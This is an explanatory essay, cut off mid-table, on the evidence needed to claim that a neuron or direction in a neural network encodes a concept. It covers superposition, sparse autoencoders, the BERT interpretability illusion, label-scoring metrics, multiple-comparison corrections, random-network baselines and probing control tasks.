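# Evidence standards for claims that a neuron or direction encodes a concept

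## What it means for a unit or direction to encode a concept

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, often report that a single neuron, or a single direction in a network's internal space, encodes a concept such as sentiment, truth or refusal. Only some of these findings have held up on new data and in new models. Part of the problem is that "encodes" can refer to at least five different claims, and an experiment that supports one may not support the others.

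### Activations, neurons and directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call the space of all such lists activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A language model produces these lists for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and neurons in the strict sense are in sub-layers called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks.

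A unit is any single component whose activation is one number, typically a neuron. A direction is a vector in a layer's activation space. An input's score on a direction is the dot product of its activation with that vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The example below uses an invented layer of two neurons, four film reviews and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Review | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score on v |
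|---|---|---|---|
| "A lovely film" (positive) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| "I laughed all evening" (positive) | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| "Two hours I want back" (negative) | 2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| "The plot makes no sense" (negative) | −2 | 1 | −0.4 |

No cut-off on neuron 1 sorts these reviews correctly, because its activation is higher for one of the negative reviews (2) than for one of the positive reviews (0). Neuron 2 has the same problem. Any cut-off between −0.4 and 1.8 on the score works. Subtracting the average activation of the negative reviews, (0, −0.5), from that of the positive reviews, (1.5, 1.5), gives (1.5, 2), which has the same direction as v and is 2.5 times as long. Researchers call this a difference-of-means vector. Neuron 1 is itself a direction, (1, 0), so every claim about a neuron is also a claim about a direction that lies along an axis.

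### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Many neurons do not stand for a single concept, which is why the direction v is needed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

One explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons. This explanation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a two-neuron example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3), "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), and "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). This scheme allows more vectors than neurons.

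Ivanitskiy and colleagues use three colours and two neurons to show what happens when concepts outnumber neurons. They give red the vector (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Neuron 1 now changes with all three colours and so has no single meaning, though each colour still has its own direction. Different mixtures can also produce the same activations. A dark red with red, green and blue amounts of (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon with amounts of (1, 2/3, 2/3), because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But if at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture. Sparsity, the condition that few concepts are active at a time, therefore makes it practical to represent more concepts than there are neurons.

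*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the name superposition for this state, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and shows that it occurs in small networks when the features are sparse. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a score can change for reasons unrelated to its concept, an effect the paper calls interference. In the colour example, a pure green input scores −1/2 on the red direction, although it contains no red.

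Superposition is a popular explanation for the polysemantic neurons of large language models, but it remains uncertain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A neuron can also pick up several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four equally common contexts, each of which determines a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three words elsewhere, for an average loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors a neuron with two meanings.

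The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known attempt to get the separate concepts back out. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is a feature's activation, which is zero for most inputs. An SAE feature is therefore a unit with a direction attached. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that random SAE features were significantly more interpretable than random neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a few hundred MLP neurons or fewer account for how a Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects, which is about as compact an account as SAE features give. They point out that earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block, where no axis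 is special, instead of the neurons inside it.

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and SAE dictionary elements among the things it may refer to, and a claim about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a label, such as positive or negative, from a network's activations. Probing only measures the activations and does not change them.

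Ablation means removing a unit or direction, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measuring what changes. For "A lovely film", removing v means subtracting 1.8 × v from (3, 0), which leaves (1.92, −1.44), a vector that scores zero on v.

Activation patching replaces part of the activation on one input with the corresponding part from another. For example, adding 2.2 × v to the activation on "Two hours I want back" gives it the same score as "A lovely film". Steering also adds a multiple of a vector while the model runs, in order to change its output, but the researcher chooses the multiple freely, and it can be far larger than any that real text produces.

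Results from any of these need a comparison. One option is a null model, a system that should lack the claimed structure, such as the same network with random weights. Other comparisons are between trained models, across seeds, checkpoints or model families. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, so models that differ only in seed share an architecture and training recipe. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point during training. A model family, such as Llama or Qwen, is a group of models from one developer with a common architecture and recipe.

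### Five claims inside "encodes"

A researcher who writes that v encodes sentiment may mean any of these:

1. Readability: one can tell a text's sentiment from its score on v.
2. Specificity: the score follows sentiment, and not the things that tend to accompany it.
3. Use: the model's later computation depends on the score.
4. Location: v is the main place, or the only place, where the model holds sentiment.
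5. Generality: other models have a direction that does the same job.

A concept can be readable from a direction v even if v is not specific to that concept. Suppose that the positive reviews in a dataset mostly end in exclamation marks, and that v tracks exclamation marks. The score would predict sentiment very well on that dataset but fail on angry complaints that use exclamation marks. Readability also depends on the reader. *Use and usability* (2026) compares this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key and the means to use it. A powerful enough classifier could work out sentiment from the raw words, so we would learn little about a network from that classifier's success on its activations. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which for two labels amount to a dot product and a cut-off.

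Even if v tracks sentiment through sarcasm, understatement and every dataset anyone tries, the model may not use it. If the next layer responds only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, changing the sentiment score will not change the output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the point with a street map. The map carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but that information plays no role when somebody uses the map to get across town.

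A model may use several directions for the same concept. For example, a later layer might compute sentiment again from the same words. Ablating v would then reduce accuracy slightly, which is evidence that the model uses v, but would leave most of the model's ability to classify sentiment intact, which is evidence against the claim that sentiment is located in v. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only structure that matters to refusal, and that the others may be unknown.

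Even when a model encodes a concept in only one place, that location may be an accident of one training run. Suppose a model loses all ability to track sentiment when one neuron is removed (the best-known candidate is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017). A second model trained from a different seed might spread the same function over forty neurons. Researchers disagree about how much generality to expect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a replication of SAE work on an open model, distinguishes a strong view, on which all models converge on the same basic parts, from a weak one, on which the parts depend on task, data and architecture. On the weak view, finding a sentiment direction in a model of product reviews gives little reason to expect one in a model of computer code.

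The list is ordered for convenience, and a later claim does not imply the earlier ones. For example, a model can use a direction that fails on specificity if the model judges reviews by their exclamation marks. Technical terms can also combine several claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so anyone who reports a feature in their sense is claiming both readability and use, and needs evidence for both.

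### What philosophers ask of a representation

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state that has the causal effects, from its content, the thing it is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports the view that "feature" causes confusion because the word is used for both. In the running example, v is the vehicle and sentiment is the content, and we need to say what relation must hold between them for v to encode sentiment.

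In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that a part U of a model represents a concept C if two conditions are met. As Ronge and colleagues quote them, U "coactivates when exhibited to instances of the concept C", and manipulating U changes the functional role of C in the prediction. In the example given, the concept is addition. The part is active every time the network adds, and without it the network can't do sums it could do before.

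The example is stricter than the definition, which requires the concept's role only to change. The example requires the ability to disappear, which would not happen in a network with a spare copy. Someone who tests by removal and expects the ability to disappear is therefore testing where the concept is located as well as whether it is used. The coactivation condition is loose if taken literally, because a neuron that fires on everything also fires on every instance of C. Freiesleben's wider account fixes this by counting telling what a concept applies to from what it does not as part of having the concept. Based on the evidence in 2023, Freiesleben thought the case for concepts in single units was very weak, because the units often coactivated only weakly with their supposed concepts and did not share their functional role.

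Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, has three criteria, which she offers as building blocks and not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Information requires that the activations h bear information about a property Z, such as a sentence's sentiment. The measure is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

that is, the uncertainty about Z at the start less the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. Nobody can compute the last term directly for a large network, but a probe's expected loss is never smaller than it, so a good probe puts a floor under the information. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on fresh reviews then indicates that the activations carry at least about 0.7 bits about sentiment.

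Use requires the system to draw on this information to perform its task. Harding proposes testing this by intervening on the activation so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain and nothing else changes. If the model then does worse, it was using the information. She asks for every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers decode Z. Changing nothing else is difficult because one activation carries many properties. An edit aimed at sentiment may also remove some information about topic, and the model would then do worse because of that loss.

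The remaining criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activation could in principle represent Z incorrectly. Harding wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. For example, a sarcastic "Great, another delay" might raise a sentiment score, and the model would then treat a complaint as praise.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman drops it. A map that is right only about the highways still serves a driver who stays on them, and a correct map held the wrong way round reliably leads its owner astray, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. That seems right about representation in general. For claims about one named concept, however, asking which inputs would count as errors helps identify which concept the unit encodes, which the other two criteria do not.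 If a unit activates on "Great, another delay", that is an error if the unit represents positive sentiment, but not if it represents cheerful words.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. On Harding's account, a researcher may conclude only that v represents sentiment for classifying film reviews. Yetman wants the state to support robust behaviour wherever the feature matters, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. Harding's version is easier to test, but Yetman's is closer to what people usually mean by "encodes sentiment". Neither requires v to be the only place where the model represents sentiment, or a second model to have anything like it.

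## Checking which inputs activate the unit

Researchers usually start by running a large collection of text through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly each one activates the unit, and looking for what the top ten or twenty have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, so a language model often reads the top examples for each feature instead and writes a short label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) describes researchers and auditors who rely on such labels to understand, audit or steer a model.

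Top-activating examples are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them. They depend on which text the researcher used, cover a tiny part of the unit's activity, and leave out every input that contains the concept but doesn't activate the unit.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

The best-known warning concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave the model 624,712 sentences from four collections of text: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's last layer at a marker token placed at the start of the sentence, and called each of the 768 positions a neuron.

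On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described a historical event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each pattern would have looked like a sound explanation of the neuron to someone who had used only that corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, a useful term for any explanation that looks convincing on the evidence first collected but fails a further check.

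The study measured how common the problem was by having annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
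|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 48% | 38% |

Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so the top sentences really did have something in common. But annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, and nobody thinks that BERT has a concept for every random direction. A readable pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a particular function in the model.

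This equality may not extend to every kind of neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, point out that the axes of a transformer's residual stream are not special, because one could rotate them and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the output. BERT's 768 positions are axes of this kind, so we should expect them to look like random directions. Inside an MLP block, the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. Researchers still have to check whether top examples for MLP neurons are better than those for random directions, which takes little effort.

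### Where the patterns come from

This happens partly because the corpora occupy different regions of activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that identified a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. As a result, the sentences furthest along a direction differ from corpus to corpus.

That explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern. They suggest that patterns appear because nearby vectors tend to have similar meanings. The furthest points in any given direction often lie close together, and so share a topic. In support, they found that when annotators had seen a pattern, the top sentences were more often about as similar to one another as near neighbours are (an average overlap score of 0.026, against 0.010 when annotators had not seen one). One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56, so some of the patterns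 were probably imaginary.

A handful of strange sentences don't fully explain the illusion, because it remained after the researchers removed the most distant 1% of the Quora questions, and even the most distant 10%. Before the removal, the most distant 1% supplied 48% of all top activations, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways in which a model might hold a concept. In all three cases, the ten sentences that activate a unit most strongly can be similar to one another. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. For positivity, the paper's example, words such as "happy" and "awesome" would become more frequent along the direction. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where a particular corpus lies.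 An example would be a sentiment direction that sorts film reviews but fails on news reports. A local concept forms clusters of similar sentences and has no direction.

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into five bands by a neuron's activation and tested whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. By chance, this would happen for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs. They found a steady trend for 23% to 30% of pairs in any one corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. If the corpora were independent, fewer than one pair in ten million would show a steady trend in all four by chance, so some global directions do seem to exist, at least for word frequencies. However, fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one corpus held in all four.

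### Choosing the inputs

The first remedy is to use several corpora and report the top examples for each separately. For a sentiment unit, the corpora might be film reviews, product reviews, news, fiction and private messages.

The second is to sample from the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of an image classifier, ResNet-50, to zero in turn and measured how much the classifier's performance changed on each image. The top 15 images, which are all that one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect on average. That is more than eight times their share of the images, but they are too few to account for much of the effect. The top 10% of images accounted for only 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone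 who looked only at the top images would have missed the dogs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise reports that a neuron's best explanation changes with the range of activations examined.

The range of activations to check includes negative values. For a sentiment direction, negative texts should be at the low end and neutral texts in the middle, so a researcher who reads only the high end does only half of the test. Many recent language models also have gated neurons, which combine two numbers that can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that shows examples for all four sign combinations, because these sometimes have quite different functions.

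The third remedy is to write near-misses, inputs that fit the proposed label but not a rival one, or the other way round. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recall a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" earned a high score, although the feature ignores most uses of the word. (The coffee feature that also fires on "coffins" is a near-miss of the opposite sort.)

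*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a calculation to show that random text rarely contains the near-misses that would expose a wrong label. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". A common scoring method uses five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The wrong label would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

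Useful near-misses for testing a sentiment unit include praise that avoids the usual words ("I laughed all evening"), criticism that uses them ("a wonderful cast, completely wasted"), sarcasm, and translations of a review.

### Precision and recall

With enough labelled inputs, we can treat the unit as a detector. Its precision is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. Its recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit.

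Suppose that a researcher reads a unit's top 20 sentences, finds that all 20 are positive, and labels it "positive sentiment". The researcher then checks 10,000 sentences from reviews, with these (invented) results:

| | Positive | Not positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Unit inactive | 1,700 | 7,900 | 9,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is 100% on the top 20 sentences and 300/400, or 75%, overall. Recall is 300/2,000, or 15%. The unit misses most positive sentences, which looking only at the top 20 would not have revealed. Reading the misses and the false alarms might suggest that the unit responds to the word "wonderful" instead. If 410 sentences contain that word and 395 of them activate the unit, the new label has a precision of 99% and a recall of 96%, and the claim about sentiment should be rejected.

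Readers comparing papers can easily confuse precision and recall, because not all papers define them the same way. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares SAE features with known features in artificial data, uses the definitions above. Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues and several others treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will activate, which swaps the two terms.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn from the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the text that fit its label (recall), and 50% of the text that activated it fit the label (precision). Within this group, higher original scores did not go with better results.

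Low recall can occur even when the label is fine. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave a language model a feature's activating examples, asked for similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated texts do not seem to explain these failures, because human judges in a blind comparison rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for other real examples. Most features passed, but a minority had a serious gap that their top examples did not reveal. The true share may be higher, because the researchers had to exclude most features in this SAE, either because they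 activated too rarely or because they did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

A known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. A change of language or script can also cause them. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. These features missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording. Karne acknowledges that part of that gap comes from choosing features that already worked in English and Russian. That choice doesn't explain why the features missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the identical text in Latin script.

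### Scores that can tell a good label from a bad one

A single score is convenient for ranking descriptions of a unit, but many popular scores are unsuitable for this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of them with two sanity checks, both of which should lower a sound score. The missing-labels check randomly deletes half of the concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow, and the extra-labels check doubles the number of labels by adding them at random, which imitates one that is too broad.

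Applying both checks to the invented sentiment unit shows what goes wrong. The figures are expected values. The last column gives the verdict from the actual study when the unit is used as the detector.

| Score | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 38% | 81% | No |
| Recall | 15% | 15% | 8% | No |
| Accuracy | 82% | 89% | 63% | No |
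| F1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 | Yes |

Precision rises when the label becomes too broad, because some false alarms now count as correct. Recall stays the same when half the positive labels are deleted at random, because the remaining positive sentences activate the unit at the same rate. Accuracy is the share of all sentences on which the unit and the label agree. Most of that agreement comes from non-positive sentences on which the unit is inactive, so a unit that never activated would still score 80%.

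F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The only metrics that passed were these two, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over every cut-off. The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept failed the missing-labels check, for much the same reason as recall. AUC, a popular measure of ranking, also failed.

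Correlation passed only on a fair sample of inputs. On a mixture of top and random inputs, it failed the extra-labels check because the large share of top inputs makes it behave like precision. The same paper then tested how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, but it reached only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, a shortcut that the SAE literature has used widely.

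People take the shortcut because fair samples are expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that it would cost about $600 to have three people check one neuron's label against every image in a dataset. They mostly showed raters the images for which the neuron's activation and a model's estimate of whether the concept was present were most informative, then weighted the answers to correct for this selection. This cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

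Raters also made errors on about 13% of images. For a rare concept, this means that most of the images a rater marks as showing it don't. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a rater with this error rate will correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,287 others. Combining several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is reduces the problem.

A unit that scores well for one concept may also score well for others. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) studied a model for tabular data and measured how much a neuron's association with one medical diagnosis stood out from its associations with the others. The highest score was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the neuron responded to only that diagnosis. The score depends on which diagnoses are included in the comparison.

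### Broad corpora and narrower claims

Some researchers reply that choosing a better corpus or claim avoids the illusion. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied next-token neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output weights closely match one word, such as "as". They argue that these neurons are more likely to behave consistently than those in the BERT study. They also drew their prompts from The Pile, a mix of code, books, academic writing and other text. The top prompts in every set they examined came from at least two parts of The Pile.

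The point about narrower claims seems to me to hold only for claims about a neuron's output. For example, one can check whether a neuron promotes the word "as" by looking at the weights, without reading any inputs, but this does not establish what the neuron responds to.

A broad corpus helps less than it appears to. In the BERT study, the top-ten activation ranges of two corpora overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus outranked all ten from the other, so the combined top ten would have contained nothing from the second corpus. Pooling the corpora would have made neuron 221 appear to have a single meaning and hidden the others. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could recur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and that they studied only top activations. A mixed corpus is useful, provided that the researcher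 examines each part separately.

A neat reading can still be true. Elhage and colleagues cite research on neurons in image models that respond to curves, for which Cammarata and colleagues collected seven different lines of evidence over two papers. A researcher with less time can limit the claim to the text tested. The confusion table above would support a modest claim such as "In English film reviews, this unit activates on the word 'wonderful.'"

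## Comparing a probe with random networks and control labels

A probe can find a label that no single unit carries, because it can combine every number in a layer. Suppose a linear probe on one layer of BERT correctly classifies 80% of new film reviews as positive or negative, when guessing would get 50%. Sentiment is readable from that layer, but this is weak evidence that BERT learned to represent it. The words of a review already carry much of the information, and even an untrained network might preserve it. The probe also has its own weights and may have learned the task itself. If the researcher tried many layers or neurons and reported the best one, luck may explain part of the score.

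### Searching thousands of neurons

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 768 positions, or 9,216 neurons in the loose sense. Suppose none of them is related to sentiment, and a researcher correlates each one with the sentiment labels of 300 sentences. The researcher keeps every neuron with p < 0.05, where p is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance. About 5% of the neurons, or 461, would pass and be mistaken for "sentiment neurons".

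The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole search, at 5% or less. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. For example, if 100 neurons had p-values below 0.00054, all of them would pass, because chance alone would produce only about five p-values that low.

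| Rule, with 300 sentences | p must be below | Correlation must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, if 100 neurons pass | 0.00054 | 0.20 |
| Bonferroni for 9,216 neurons | 0.0000054 | 0.26 |

If the 9,216 neurons were independent, the highest correlation among them by chance would typically be about 0.23, just below the corrected threshold. The threshold is still a low standard for a sentiment neuron, because a neuron with a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only 7% of the variation in the labels.

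Brain imaging has a famous example of an uncorrected search. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks of space a scanner measures, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Without correction, 16 voxels were significant at p < 0.001, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. No voxels were significant after either kind of correction, even at a threshold of 0.25.

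False positives in the fMRI scan of a dead salmon passed both a strict threshold (p < 0.001) and a minimum cluster size (three voxels), which many researchers had hoped would be enough protection. They passed partly because neighbouring voxels are correlated, so false positives tend to cluster. Neurons in a transformer are correlated too. The residual stream carries values forward from layer to layer, so an accidental correlation at position 221 in one layer is likely to appear at position 221 in the next, where it can look like a replication.

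In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem from the non-independence error, in which a researcher picks a voxel for its high correlation and then reports that correlation as the effect size. The chance variation that helped the voxel get picked also inflates the reported correlation. The correlation for the best of 9,216 neurons is inflated in the same way, even if it passes a corrected threshold. A researcher can avoid both problems by using 150 of the sentences to choose the neuron and the other 150 to test it. Only one neuron is tested, so no correction is necessary, and a correlation of 0.16 is enough for statistical significance.

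### A p-value from random networks

Correcting for the search does not account for information that was already in the input. That requires a comparison with a network that receives the same input but has learned nothing. Interpretability researchers have made this comparison since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which show which parts of an input matter to a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) recounts that many aspects of the maps stayed the same after the researchers randomized the model or the labels.

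Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a general test. For a probe, it goes like this:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its score on held-out data.
2. Build B null networks, for example by drawing all the weights again at random.
3. Train a fresh probe on each null network, with the same data and settings, and record its score.
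4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If the real network scores 80% and two of 20 random networks also reach 80%, p is 3/21, or 0.14. The formula works because, if the real network were no different from the B random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real network as one of the group. Without the added 1, a real network that beat all 20 random ones would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

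Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. The first version of their paper used 20 random networks for each task. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 IMDb film reviews and trained a linear probe on every layer. The probes on the pretrained layers all did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random networks. The later layers did show a clear upward trend.

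The random networks probably do well because they still give each word its own consistent, if meaningless, vector. Averaging those vectors over a review roughly preserves how often each word appears, so a probe can learn from labelled examples that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. The probe therefore learns about sentiment from the labels, and the network only has to give different words different vectors.

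The result was more favourable for part of speech (noun, verb and so on). Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tag each word in 500 sentences from a standard dataset. Probes on BERT's middle layers, where earlier studies had also found the highest accuracy, did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes on the other layers did not. Even in the middle layers, the advantage over the random networks was much smaller than the advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

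The third task came from research on whether language models contain a map of the world. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, on their names. This time the null networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomized only the transformer blocks above them. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts. It was already about 0.45 at the embeddings, and random blocks lowered it to about 0.38. (The first version of the paper printed 0.12 for the embeddings, which cannot be right if random blocks lowered the score to 0.38; a revision of November 2026 corrects it.)

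The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the spread among the random networks. Random networks vary little on this task, so a small advantage is easy to distinguish from luck. The model does seem to add something to its representation of places, but most of the information the probe uses was present before the first block ran.

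### How many random networks are enough

With 20 random networks, p cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. A layer therefore passes at 0.05 only if it beats all 20, and a single random network that matches it raises p to 0.095. The sentiment result does not show that pretrained BERT is no better than a random network, because a layer that beat 19 of the 20 would still fail.

The researchers also tested all 12 layers, so the significance threshold needs correcting for 12 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null networks. With only 20, no layer could pass, however large its advantage, including the middle layers on part of speech. The November 2026 revision uses 100 null networks, which makes the smallest possible p 0.0099, still above the threshold. Searching all 9,216 neurons with the same correction would take at least 184,319 null networks.

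It takes less computation to record only the best layer's score in each network and compare the real network's best score with those of the null networks. Every network then has the same number of chances to score well, so a single p-value covers the whole search. Twenty null networks are enough for this, though 100 would give a more stable result. The computation needed is usually small because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, nobody has to retrain the original model, and several kinds of null need at most one pass of the data through a network.

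### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) changed the labels instead of the network to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "The" might always be tagged as a verb and "cat" as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

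Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A high value means that the probe does well on real tags but cannot easily memorise arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang compared the selectivity of linear and MLP probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. MLP probes have a hidden layer and can learn more complicated rules than linear probes.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
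|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
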